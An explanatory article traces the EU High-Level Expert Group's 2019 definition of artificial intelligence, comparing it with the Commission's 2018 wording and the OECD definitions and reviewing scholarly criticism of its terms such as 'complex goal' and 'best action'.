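# The EU High-Level Expert Group's 2019 definition of AI and its legacy

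## What does the 2019 definition say, and where did it come from?

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), a panel of outside advisers to the European Commission, published a short paper that defines artificial intelligence both as a kind of system and as a scientific discipline. AI systems are software, sometimes combined with hardware, that people design and give a complex goal. They perceive their environment, interpret the data they collect, reason about the data and decide on the best action. The discipline includes machine learning, machine reasoning and robotics. The group needed the definition for two of its own documents, the ethics guidelines it published the same month and the policy recommendations it published in June 2019. The 2019 text is one of the forerunners of the AI Act, a law the European Union adopted five years later, which has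 to define AI for a different purpose.

### The expert group and its task

The Commission published a call for members on 9 March 2018, closed it a month later and chose 52 experts, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They came from universities, companies and interest groups, and included the computer scientists Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. The Commission wanted the group to provide ethics guidelines, recommendations on policy and investment, and help with future legislative proposals, but its list of tasks did not include a definition of AI.

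Members raised the question of how to define AI at the group's first meeting, in Brussels on 27 June 2018. According to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), Commission officials replied that clarity was important but that the group "should not spend all its time" on the question "What is AI?" The officials described AI as bringing autonomy into artefacts, and they favoured a broad definition. The group could work on one in parallel as long as this did not delay its main tasks. There was also a call for a definition that would not favour any particular technique. Before the meeting closed, Ala-Pietilä invited suggestions for a sub-group on the scope of AI and urged efficiency.

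The definition remained a minor part of the group's work through the autumn. The European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018) lists a report on the "AI Definition Workstream" as the fifth of six agenda items for a meeting of an hour and three quarters on 20 September. For 8 November, the Commission scheduled three-hour sessions for twelve other sub-groups and offered the definition group a room over lunch, according to its *Agenda AI HLEG Meeting* (2018).

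A workshop that same day in September had shown why the group needed a definition. Participants said that lawyers, policy makers and technicians each have their "own language", according to the European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018), and they found the line between AI and regular software "blurry". Some experts wanted to first divide AI into four types that might need their own recommendations: internet AI, business AI, "sense AI" such as facial recognition, and autonomous systems. Others thought that the law should not treat AI differently from other software. The group was about to advise everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, so it needed at least a rough agreement on who those people were.

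### A working definition

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its draft, *A definition of AI*, on 18 December 2018. In it, the group explains that it wants to avoid misunderstandings, give people outside the field a shared basis of knowledge, and provide useful detail for the discussions on ethics and policy. It then calls its description "a very crude oversimplification of the state of the art" and says it does not intend to define all AI techniques precisely, but to summarise the understanding of AI on which its other documents rely.

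That makes the text a working definition, which a group adopts so that its members and readers mean roughly the same thing by a word. The Commission treated its own earlier one-sentence description of AI the same way. FragDenStaat, a German freedom-of-information platform, has published a document in which the Commission's digital department (DG CONNECT) explains that there is no agreed formal definition of AI, only a working one.

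The High-Level Expert Group on AI could use a word such as "complex" in its definition without saying how complex a goal has to be, because the definition had no legal force. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) states that the guidelines are not legally binding and are not an official Commission document, so a company could disagree with the group about whether its scheduling software was AI without legal consequences. By contrast, the AI Act does not directly apply to a product that falls outside its definition of an "AI system", as the law firm Stevens & Bolton's *Defining AI* (2025) explains. Disputes about that wording can end up in court, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on AI definitions under act* (2025).

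### Three texts in a year

The group started from a definition in the Commission's Communication of 25 April 2018, which launched the EU's AI strategy. The Communication defined AI as systems that "display intelligent behaviour" by studying their surroundings and acting, with some autonomy, to achieve particular goals. It added that these systems can be software alone, such as voice assistants and search engines, or can be built into devices such as robots, cars and drones. The definition is easy to read but nearly circular, since it explains artificial intelligence by intelligent behaviour. SwissCore's *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence for Europe* points out that it also covers only systems and leaves out AI as a discipline.

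The expert group quoted this sentence at the start of its December draft, expanded it, and then revised the expanded version for April 2019. The table shows the main wording of the three texts side by side.

| | Commission, April 2018 | AI HLEG draft, December 2018 | AI HLEG final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | systems that "display intelligent behaviour" | "systems designed by humans" | "software (and possibly also hardware) systems designed by humans" |
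| Goal | "specific goals" | "a complex goal" | "a complex goal" |
| Taking in data | "analysing their environment" | "perceiving their environment" and interpreting data | the same, plus "through data acquisition" |
| From data to decision | no wording | "reasoning on the knowledge derived from this data" | "reasoning on the knowledge, or processing the information, derived from this data" |
| Action | "taking actions – with some degree of autonomy" | "deciding the best action(s) to take (according to pre-defined parameters)" | "deciding the best action(s) to take" |
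| Method | no wording | no wording | "either use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model" |
| Adapting to results | no wording | optional | optional |
| AI as a discipline | no wording | machine learning, machine reasoning, robotics | the same wording as the draft |

Between April and December 2018, the group removed the two vaguest terms in the Commission's definition, "intelligence" and "autonomy", and replaced them with a sequence of operations: perceive, interpret, reason, decide. Removing "autonomy" was the more surprising change, because Commission officials had used it to explain AI to the group in June.

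The 2019 revisions are smaller, and most of them accommodate machine learning, in which a system derives a numerical model from examples or feedback. The group dropped the draft's statement that a system chose its action "according to pre-defined parameters". That phrase fits a program whose criteria somebody wrote in advance, but it fits a neural network poorly, because training sets the numbers that determine the network's output. The group also added "processing the information" alongside reasoning, probably for a similar reason. A neural network labels a photograph by doing arithmetic on its pixels, and many people would hesitate to call this reasoning on knowledge.

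The final definition adds a clause on method, which says that an AI system may use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model. This clause clearly covers a network that engineers train once and then leave unchanged. The draft's passage on learning did not obviously cover such a network, because it mentioned only systems that adapt after seeing the effects of their own actions.

In a footnote to the words "designed by humans", the group also acknowledges that people may use AI techniques to optimise the design of an AI system. Without the footnote, a reader might have excluded systems from the definition if their structure came partly from an automated search.

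The web page for the European Commission's *A definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was still dated 18 December 2018 in August 2026, so a citation with that date may refer to either the draft or the 2019 version. The University of Bergen's *What is artificial intelligence?* uses wording close to the draft's, without the 2019 changes.

### Why rationality took the place of intelligence

Much of the December draft explains how an AI system works. The group begins with the word "intelligence", which it calls a vague concept in both machines and humans, although psychologists, biologists and neuroscientists have studied it at length. AI researchers mostly work with rationality, which the group defines as the ability to choose the best action for a certain goal, given the criteria to optimise and the resources available.

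The idea comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which the group cites in the third edition (2009). Russell and Norvig sort definitions of AI by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and whether they measure a machine against human beings or against an ideal of rationality. They choose rational behaviour. *A.I. go by many names* (2024) similarly distinguishes a humanistic approach to defining AI from a rationalistic one, in which AI consists of agents that perceive their environment and act on it.

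An agent, in the textbook, is anything that perceives through sensors and acts through actuators. A rational agent picks the action that it can expect to score highest on some measure of performance, given everything it has perceived so far and whatever knowledge its designers built in. In symbols, if *e* stands for the sequence of perceptions, *K* for the built-in knowledge and *U* for the performance measure, the agent chooses

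*a\** = argmax over *a* of E[*U* | *a*, *e*, *K*],

that is, the action *a* for which the expected value of *U* is greatest. The standard depends on the evidence that the agent has. If a rug hides the dirt from a cleaning robot's camera, and the robot has no other sign of dirt, staying still can be the rational choice even though the floor is filthy.

Defining AI by rationality suited a committee of lawyers, engineers and philosophers because they could ask what a system's goal was, what it could perceive and how it chose, without having to settle what a mind is or compare a search engine with a person. The group admits that rationality is only part of intelligence, though it considers that part significant, and critics have since objected to the criterion. The OECD, whose definition followed in May 2019, drew on the same textbook.

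### The floor-cleaning system

The group explains the parts of a rational system with one running example, a machine that cleans the floor of a room when the floor is dirty. (Russell and Norvig also introduce their agents with a vacuum cleaner, one that moves between two squares.)

The machine first needs sensors to pick up the data relevant to its goal, in this case a camera that photographs the floor. A keyboard, a website or a thermometer can also serve as a sensor.

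The picture then goes to the reasoning module, which first has to interpret it. The group stresses that this is much harder for a machine than for a person, because a machine receives a picture only as a string of zeros and ones. Pictures are unstructured data, meaning data without a known organisation, unlike the rows of a database. The module has to work out from this data whether the floor is clean. It then reasons about the best action, which is to start cleaning if the floor is dirty and to stay still otherwise.

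In the last step, the system acts through its actuators. The cleaning system sends a signal that switches on a vacuum cleaner. This may change the room, so when the cycle starts again, the next photograph may show a different floor. Actuators can also be software, so a program that never moves anything physical can still act in the group's sense.

Nearly all of the difficulty in this example is in the interpretation. The decision is a single if-then rule, and the "best action" is one of only two. Most systems have more actions to choose from, and finding the best one may take more time or computing power than anyone has. The group acknowledges this in the draft, which says that rational AI systems do not always choose the best action and achieve "only bounded rationality" because their resources are limited. The economist Herbert Simon had introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how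 people decide. A chess program, for example, cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and plays the best move it has found.

The group put this concession in the body of its paper but left it out of the definition, which includes "deciding the best action(s)" without qualification. The entry on AI in the draft guidelines' glossary consists of the definition and a pointer to the separate paper. Someone who read only that entry, and took it literally, could conclude that the chess program is not AI.

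### Rules, learned models and adaptation

The final text's clause on symbolic rules and numeric models covers how the cleaning machine comes to recognise dirt. In symbolic AI, people write down rules and facts in a form that other people can read. The classic example is the expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge as a long list of if-then rules. For the cleaning machine, a programmer could write a rule that any patch of floor much darker than its surroundings is dirt, but this rule would soon fail on shadows and patterned carpets.

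The High-Level Expert Group on AI recommends machine learning for such problems, which people solve easily but cannot put into precise rules. In supervised learning, the simplest kind, developers give the system many pictures of floors, each labelled clean or dirty. A neural network consists of small processing units with weighted connections between them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the network's answers and the correct ones. The developers then test the network on new pictures. The group warns that some error always remains, so accuracy, the share of correct answers, is an essential measure. Deep learning is the same approach with several layers of units between input and output.

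In reinforcement learning, the system makes decisions over time without being given correct answers to copy. A reward signal marks each decision as good or bad, and the goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The group's example is a system that recommends things to buy.

None of these methods is compulsory. According to the draft, a plain rational system changes its environment but does not change its own behaviour over time. After each action, a "learning rational system" perceives the new state of the environment, works out how successful the action was, and adjusts its rules and its way of deciding. A cleaning machine of this kind would photograph the floor again after vacuuming and, if dirt remained, try something else next time. In both the draft and the final definition, the group writes that AI systems "can" adapt. An expert system whose rules have not changed since the 1980s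 and a neural network that stopped learning when its makers shipped it therefore both count as AI if they meet the other conditions.

### AI as a discipline

The second half of the definition lists what AI researchers work on, and the list is the same in the draft and the final text. Machine learning comes first, with deep learning and reinforcement learning as examples. Machine reasoning covers knowledge representation (finding a form in which a computer can store what is known), drawing inferences from that knowledge, planning and scheduling, search through large sets of possible solutions, and optimisation (picking the best of those solutions). The group notes in the draft that the reasoning part of a system usually combines several of these.

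Robotics is the third branch, which the group describes as "AI in action in the physical world". A robot has to perceive, reason and act amid the uncertainty of real surroundings, and building one also requires mechanical engineering and control theory, which lie outside AI. The list opens with "such as", so it leaves room for other techniques. It describes a research field and was never a test for whether a product is AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, however, did include a list of techniques in its legal test.

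The draft also briefly covers matters that the ethics guidelines would need. Unbalanced training data can lead a system to favour some groups over others, and some machine learning techniques are so opaque that nobody can trace the reason for a decision. The group distinguishes narrow AI, which performs one or a few specific tasks, from general AI, which could perform most of the activities that humans can. It classes every system in use in 2018 as narrow. It lists common sense reasoning, self-awareness and the ability of a machine to define its own purpose among the obstacles to general AI.

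The expert group wrote that current AI systems receive their goal from a human and do not define their own, although some machine learning systems have more freedom in choosing how to reach it. The definition's phrase "given a complex goal" is based on the assumption that a person has supplied the goal.

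## How well does it work as a definition?

Participants in the group's 2018 workshop called the border between AI and ordinary software blurry, so that border is the natural place to test the definition. The table gives one interpretation of how the final wording applies to four systems, not a published finding.

The thermostat is digital and turns the heating on below a set temperature. The benefits program calculates a family's payments from fixed rules. The image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph, outputs a label such as "cat" and does nothing else. The agent is a language model connected to software tools. A user asks it to repair a faulty program, and it reads and edits the files, runs tests and tries again if they fail.

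| Element of the 2019 definition | Thermostat | Benefits program | Image classifier | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software designed by humans | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Complex goal | doubtful | doubtful | probably | yes |
| Acquires data from its environment | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Interprets the data | barely | barely | yes | yes |
| Reasons or processes information | yes | yes | yes | yes |
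| Decides the best action | yes, out of two | doubtful | doubtful | yes |
| Acts in the physical or digital dimension | yes | yes | doubtful | yes |
| Symbolic rules or a learned numeric model | rule | rules | model | model |
| Verdict | probably out | undecided | probably in | clearly in |

The agent fits the definition best, although the group wrote it years before such agents came into common use. The agent even matches the optional clause on adapting, since it receives test results that show what its last change did. The definition clearly excludes only an old mechanical thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as it warms and breaks a circuit, because the thermostat contains no software.

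The classifier arguably does not decide on an action. In the group's floor-cleaning example, recognising dirt is part of interpretation, and the decision to switch on the vacuum cleaner comes afterwards. A classifier that outputs only a label stops at interpretation. Two passages in the December draft still support counting it as AI. The High-Level Expert Group on AI uses "AI system" for any AI-based component, because AI is usually embedded in a larger system. The Commission's definition, which the group quotes as its starting point, also lists image analysis software as an example of AI. Neither passage is part of the group's own definition, so someone who reads only that definition will not see them.

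The benefits program takes in data through a web form, processes it and follows symbolic rules. However, it works out the one amount the law prescribes, without comparing possible actions. If paying that amount counts as "the best action", then almost any program that gives correct answers decides on the best action. Yet the group clearly meant to include rule-based expert systems, and the wording gives no reason to treat a benefits officer's rules differently from a doctor's.

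### What is a complex goal?

Only the words "complex goal" can exclude a digital thermostat from the definition. The University of Bergen omits those words when it restates the definition, and under its version a thermostat would almost certainly be AI. The group's own example fits the word "complex" badly, because cleaning a dirty floor is no more complex a goal than keeping a room at 20 degrees.

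The example makes sense if "complex" refers to the work of reaching the goal, since interpreting the picture of the floor is hard for a machine. The floor cleaner and the classifier then meet the definition. The thermostat doesn't, because it only compares two numbers, and the benefits program probably doesn't, because its programmers know every step in advance. If "complex" instead means that the goal itself has many conditions, the benefits program qualifies, since benefits law may contain hundreds of them, but the classifier no longer does, because its goal fits into one short sentence.

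Difficulty is closer to what people usually mean by AI, but what counts as difficult changes over time. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) quotes John McCarthy, a founder of the field: "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". A definition based on difficulty would therefore stop covering systems as engineers mastered the tasks those systems perform.

### How often must a rational system be right?

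Schuett, a legal scholar, also argues that rationality is too vague to define AI. He criticizes the standard in Russell and Norvig's textbook, which is to choose the action with the best expected result. He objects that in many cases nobody can establish in advance which action that is. Even if somebody could, no system would choose it every time, and Schuett asks how often a system has to do so to count as rational. Trincado Castán (2024) repeats the question in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*.

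Schuett does not discuss the expert group's definition, but his objection also applies to it, because the group took its model from the same textbook and wrote "deciding the best action(s)" into the definition. The group's remark about bounded rationality only partly answers the objection, because the group concedes that systems fall short of the best action but does not set a minimum for how good the action must be.

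A better answer is to interpret "deciding the best action" as a description of what designers build a system to do, however often it succeeds. This also deals with another of Schuett's examples, a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians. If AI had to achieve its goals, this car would not be AI, although it is more dangerous than one that works. But under this interpretation, the phrase excludes very little. Designers also build thermostats to choose the better of two actions, so again only the word "complex" can exclude them.

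### Schuett's six requirements

Schuett's wider conclusion is that lawmakers should not use the term AI to set the scope of a law, because no existing definition is good enough. He bases this on six requirements, which he draws from EU and US law and from good legislative practice:

- A legal definition must not be over-inclusive, that is, cover cases that need no regulation given the law's objective. EU law has to be proportionate.
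- It must not be under-inclusive, that is, miss cases that the law should cover, or the law will be ineffective.
- It must be precise enough for people to determine clearly whether a case falls under it.
- It must be understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge.
- It should be practicable, so that people can apply it with little effort and with the information they usually have.
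- It should be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

Schuett judges that existing definitions fail the first three requirements and meet the last, while their understandability and practicability are debatable. The expert group's definition would do about the same. It covers game-playing programs, which Schuett gives as an example of systems that clearly need no regulation. It may miss the benefits program, although an error there can deprive a family of its income. In slides on the AI Act, COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, makes the general point that "less fancy software systems" also threaten safety, health and fundamental rights.

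The words "complex" and "best" are imprecise. A lay reader can follow the floor cleaner example but may not know what it means to "learn a numeric model". A developer's documents will show whether a system uses rules or a learned model, so that clause can be applied in practice, but they will rarely show whether the system's actions are the best. The definition's strength is its flexibility, since it covers the language-model agent without any change.

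The group can fairly answer some of these criticisms, because it disclaimed precision and was not writing a law. Over-inclusion and under-inclusion depend on a law's objective, so those two objections matter only to someone who wants to copy the wording into legislation. The lack of precision is harder to excuse, because the office that runs the benefits program cannot tell from the definition whether the group's ethics guidelines apply to it. The technical language also deserves criticism, since the group wanted to help readers outside the field.

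### Systems that do only part of the list

*The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence* (Sartor, with Francesca Lagioia, 2020), a study for the European Parliament, accepts the group's definition with the proviso that most AI systems perform only a fraction of the activities it lists. Some recognise faces or plants, some translate or filter spam, and others recommend purchases. Self-driving vehicles and care robots may combine many such abilities.

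Sartor offers this as a qualification, not a reason to reject the definition, but it matters to anyone who reads the wording literally. The group joined the elements with "and", so a system apparently needs all of them. If most AI systems lack some, the definition describes a complete system without specifying how much a system can lack and still qualify. Counting every AI-based component as an AI system helps with the image classifier, but it leaves open what makes a component "AI-based". The floor cleaner's decision to start is a single if-then rule, which few people would call AI on its own. The disclaimer excuses the group from describing every technique, but it doesn't settle which parts of the group's own list are necessary.

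### Is one definition of any use to lawyers?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, Bertolini (2020) objects to any general definition of AI. He argues that the term covers things as different as a driverless car, a smart toothbrush and an expert system for medical diagnosis, and that the usual criteria are too broad and vague to support clear regulation. The same technology can also need different rules in different settings. Facial recognition is less of a problem when it unlocks a phone than when it is used for mass surveillance.

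Bertolini would therefore regulate one class of applications at a time. European countries already have separate liability rules for medical malpractice and road accidents, and he sees no reason to merge them because doctors and cars will both use AI. Schuett similarly proposes that lawmakers name the techniques, applications and capabilities that cause the risks they want to reduce, such as reinforcement learning, facial recognition or the ability to interact physically with the environment.

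Whether the expert group's definition suits liability law depends on whether the systems it covers share a feature that creates the same problem everywhere. Opacity is a plausible candidate, and Bertolini himself expects the opacity and complexity of many AI applications to make it hard for victims to prove who caused their injury. But the definition includes systems with symbolic rules that people can read, so the systems it covers are not all opaque. This makes it a poor basis for liability law, but not for ethics guidelines, which can give general advice without deciding who pays for an accident.

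Bertolini's later work gives a broad category a larger role. In 2020 he considered it insufficient and unnecessary to distinguish technologies by their anticipated risk. In a follow-up study with the same title, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Bertolini (2025) recommends strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible for each.

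### Purpose and social setting

Johannes Dahlke argues in *A.I. go by many names* that common definitions of AI emphasise technical properties and neglect what people want the technology for. In his example, a light bulb's goal is to emit light, but its purpose is to illuminate the places where people are. The expert group's definition, which Dahlke does not single out, fits his description because it mentions a goal but no purpose.

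Dahlke also shows that the boundaries of a purely technical definition can become unclear. A linear regression program, which fits a straight line to data, takes in data, minimises an error and improves its fit as more data arrive, so it formally meets the usual criteria, although it cannot choose which variables to include. Dahlke's own definition adds that AI serves to automate human labour or augment human intelligence, and that people's expectations of its autonomy may change.

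The addition explains why AI matters to society, but it would not have settled the four cases. The benefits program automates a clerk's work, and even a thermostat saves someone from adjusting the boiler by hand. Dahlke's definition could exclude them only through its technical requirement that a system "infer concepts", which might also exclude expert systems whose rules people wrote by hand. His objection is fair as a comment on what the group left out, but it does less to show that the group drew the line in the wrong place.

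### A phrase the group did not write

One criticism of the expert group's definition rests on a mistake. Trincado Castán praises the OECD's 2019 definition for avoiding the word "intelligence" and contrasts it with the group's, which he quotes in footnote 48 as defining AI as systems that "display intelligent behaviour". That wording is the Commission's, from April 2018. He cites the group's December draft, which opens by quoting the Commission's definition and gives the group's own only at the end, six pages later.

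The group dropped intelligence as a criterion because the concept was vague, and Trincado Castán prefers the OECD's wording for the same reason. The question about rationality he takes from Schuett does apply to the group's definition.

### From definition to measurement

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, put the definition to practical use in AI Watch, a project it launched in December 2018 to monitor the development and uptake of AI in Europe. The Centre had to decide which companies and research groups to count. In *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues (2020) reviewed 55 documents from 1955 to 2019, of which 29 came from governments and other institutions, 23 from researchers and three from market analysts. They concluded that most definitions were vague and described an ideal rather than something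 measurable. The four recurring features were perceiving the environment, processing information, making decisions and achieving specific goals.

*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, used the expert group's definition as its starting point because it was "very comprehensive". It covered perception, interpretation, decision making, adaptation and goals, while other definitions left some of these out. The report noted that many readers might find the definition "highly technical", and it recommended simpler alternatives for purposes such as business surveys, including the Commission's sentence of April 2018. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, started from that sentence for its 2021 survey of companies and added a list of technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning.

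The choice shows that the definition covered the field well, but it was not an outside endorsement. The Joint Research Centre is part of the Commission, which appointed the expert group, and one of the group's members, Virginia Dignum, was among the experts who commented on the report.

The researchers could not use a definition made of abstract functions to decide whether a particular company worked on AI, so they turned it into a taxonomy and a list of keywords. They collected 25,600 papers published in 137 specialised journals in 2005, 2009 and 2017, and looked for the most frequent keywords. They added terms from companies' descriptions of their activities, and analysed about 64,000 documents from research and industry with a statistical method that groups words by topic. Specialists then reviewed the results.

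Some keywords, such as "deep learning" and "face recognition", are enough on their own to classify something as AI. Others, such as "classification" and "industrial robot", count only when they appear with one of the stronger terms. This makes the boundary easier to apply, but it then depends on how a system is described rather than how it works. The benefits program would count as AI if its maker described it with the right words.

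The taxonomy has five core domains: reasoning, planning, learning, communication and perception. Samoili and colleagues based it on the expert group's account of the field, which they considered too academic for their purpose. They added cross-cutting domains for systems that interact with each other or with the physical world, including robots and automated vehicles, for AI services that companies sell, often through the cloud, and for ethics and philosophy. The separate domains for communication and perception match Sartor's suggestion that the group's list of disciplines could include language, perception and vision.

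The keyword searches also had gaps. The expert group had listed knowledge representation and reasoning from the start, but it entered the taxonomy only after the outside specialists asked to add areas that the research and industry sources had captured poorly.

The Commission had proposed a legal definition of AI for the AI Act when the Joint Research Centre published its second edition, *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, in October 2021. The report added the legal definition to its review but kept the earlier taxonomy and keywords, because the researchers still needed an operational definition to mark out the field they were measuring.

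## How is it related to the OECD definition?

Weeks after the expert group published its final text, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own definition of an AI system. Both definitions describe a system that pursues a goal and affects its surroundings, and both go back to Russell and Norvig's rational agent, but there is no direct evidence that the EU paper influenced the OECD. The OECD definition is easier to meet, because a system only has to produce an output such as a prediction and does not have to decide on the best action.

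### The OECD's expert group

In 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy formed an informal expert group to propose a set of AI principles, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). The group, AIGO for short, had more than 50 members, including government officials, trade unionists and staff of IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI. Its work informed the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a legally non-binding text that ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that the OECD's 36 member countries signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

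The OECD defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that serves "human-defined objectives" by producing predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence real or virtual environments. It adds that such systems are designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy".

AIGO had worked out a fuller model behind this short text. In November 2018 it set up a subgroup on the question "What is AI?", led by Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher from Slovenia, and Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator. AIGO approved the resulting model in February 2019, and the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* explains it. In this model, an AI system has sensors that collect raw data from the environment, an "operational logic" that turns the data into an output that serves the system's objectives, and actuators that use the output to change the environment.

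In the longer definition that goes with this model, the system perceives its environment, abstracts what it perceives into a model, and uses that model to form options for information or action. A model here is a representation of all or part of the environment. Experts can write it by hand, or a machine learning algorithm can derive it from data. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, perceives the positions of the stones and proposes its next move using a model of good moves that it learned by playing against itself. A model made of fixed rules may produce only one recommendation, while a probabilistic model can produce several, with different levels of confidence.

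### The two 2019 definitions compared

| Element | AI HLEG, April 2019 | OECD Recommendation, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | "software (and possibly also hardware) systems designed by humans" | a "machine-based system" |
| Goal | "a complex goal" | "human-defined objectives" |
| From data to output | perceive, interpret, reason or process information, decide | no wording; AIGO's longer version has perceive, abstract into models, form options |
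| Output | "the best action(s)" | predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| Where it has effects | "physical or digital dimension" | "real or virtual environments" |
| Method | symbolic rules or a learned numeric model | no wording |
| Autonomy | no wording | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adapting to results | optional | no wording |

The EU group's definition only implies, with the word "given", that a person sets the goal. The OECD's definition states this explicitly but doesn't require the goal to be complex, so it is very broad. A digital thermostat meets the short definition because it decides when to turn on the heating, serves an objective that a person has set, and influences a real room. The words on autonomy don't exclude it, since even a very low level of autonomy counts. AIGO's longer version gives a better reason to leave the thermostat out, because a device that compares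 two numbers hardly has a model of its environment.

Trincado Castán cites a similar criticism from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. The centre considered the OECD's wording a solid plain-language definition but thought it would be hard to apply without examples of what is and is not AI.

The OECD's list of outputs settles some cases that the EU wording leaves open. An image classifier that only outputs the label "cat" makes a prediction, so it fits the list whether or not a label counts as an action. The benefits program makes a decision, or at least a recommendation to the official who pays out the money. The OECD definition also avoids Schuett's question of how often a system must find the best action, because it does not mention one. On autonomy, the OECD text is closer to the Commission's sentence of April 2018 than to the expert group's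 definition.

### A credit score and a loan officer

One of the OECD's examples is a credit-scoring system. It takes in data on people and on whether they repaid past loans, along with rules that people wrote. It builds a statistical model from these and uses it to recommend a score for each applicant. A person or a machine must then grant or refuse the loan.

If software scores loan applicants and a loan officer makes the decision, the software has arguably not decided on any action, and a literal reader of the EU definition could exclude it. If the bank lets the software reject everyone below a certain score, the software does decide, and the EU definition covers it. The OECD definition covers both arrangements because the score is a recommendation. The difference between the definitions matters to applicants because an officer who nearly always follows the score gives them little more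 protection than automatic rejection does.

AIGO went further by allowing people to serve as sensors and actuators. The loan officer is then the actuator, and a clerk who records an applicant's income can be a sensor. In the EU group's account, the keyboard is the sensor and the clerk is outside the system.

This makes it harder to say where an AI system ends. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) points out that if a system consists of sensors, operational logic and actuators, the scoring software is an AI system only together with the bank's staff, which is not what most people mean by the term. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* similarly suggests that "machine-based" may be too limiting when people complete the system. The short definition in the Recommendation avoids most of this difficulty because it does not mention sensors or actuators.

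### Did the EU paper influence the OECD?

Judging by the dates, the EU definition could have influenced the OECD's. The EU group published its draft in December 2018, about two months before AIGO approved its model. The final EU text came too late to influence the model, but early enough to influence the Recommendation.

The two groups also shared members. Nozha Boujemaa, a research director at the French computer science institute Inria, and Robert Kroplewski, who represented Poland's digital minister, belonged to the EU group and appear on the OECD's list of AIGO participants. Two Commission officials, Irina Orssich and Jean-Yves Roger, were also AIGO members. These people could have carried ideas in either direction, but there is no record that they did so with the definition. Boujemaa helped lead AIGO's subgroup on the life cycle of AI systems, not the one that defined them.

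In *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, the OECD attributes its view of AI to the 2009 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI also cites. The chapter's references do not include the EU paper. The wording fits this account, because the terms the two groups share, such as "sensors", "actuators" and "perceive", are also in the textbook. The EU group's more distinctive phrases, such as "complex goal" and "structured or unstructured data", do not appear in the OECD definition.

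The most interesting possible exception is the word "human-defined". AIGO's own paper, as Sun and colleagues quote it, mentions only "a given set of Objectives", so somebody added the word between that paper and the Recommendation. The EU draft could have prompted the addition, since it says that AI systems receive their goals from a human. But the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023), in *On the Brussels-Washington Consensus About the Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the same phrase was in early drafts of an international standard on AI terminology, a project that started in 2018. Wael Diab, chair of the standards committee responsible for AI, contributed to AIGO's subgroups. The standard is therefore at least as plausible a source as the EU draft.

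Sun and colleagues studied the wider history of such definitions. They searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 that discuss what an "AI model" or "AI system" is, screened 896 papers and kept 37. They also manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, focusing on the EU, the United States and China, and traced which definitions drew on earlier ones.

Most of the official definitions trace back to the OECD, and through it to Russell and Norvig's textbook. For example, AIGO's "operational logic" is nearly identical to the textbook's "agent function", which assigns an action to every possible sequence of perceptions. The definition passed from AIGO's paper to the Recommendation, and then to the EU AI Act and the US standards institute NIST's framework for managing AI risks. Sun and colleagues quote the EU expert group several times as an example of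 how people define AI systems, but don't mention the group in their written account of the lineage.

This method cannot rule out influence that left no trace in citations or wording, such as a conversation between members of the two groups. But the common source, which both groups name, is enough to explain the resemblance.

### The 2023 revision

OECD countries approved a new version of the definition in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. The new version still covers machine-based systems, but their objectives can now be "explicit or implicit". Such a system "infers" from its input how to produce its outputs, which can be predictions, recommendations, decisions or, as a new category, "content". These outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. AI systems, under the same definition, vary in their autonomy and in their "adaptiveness after deployment".

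An explanatory memorandum published the following March gives several reasons why "human-defined" no longer fitted (OECD, 2024). A programmer may state an objective explicitly, for instance as a score that a game-playing program has to maximise. But an objective can also be implicit in rules or training data. The rule that a self-driving car must stop at a red light serves to prevent accidents, even if the code contains no reference to accidents. When a language model learns to imitate human writing, people have chosen the data and the training method, but nobody has written down every objective the model will end up with.

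"Infers" covers the step in which a system produces an output from its input. In the memorandum, it also covers the earlier stage in which developers derive a model from data. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition includes generative AI, which produces text, images and video. Each word of a generated text was arguably already a decision, but few readers would have thought of it that way. "Adaptiveness" refers to systems that continue to change in use, such as speech recognition that adjusts to its owner's voice. The definition requires only that systems vary in adaptiveness, so it still includes a system that never changes after release.

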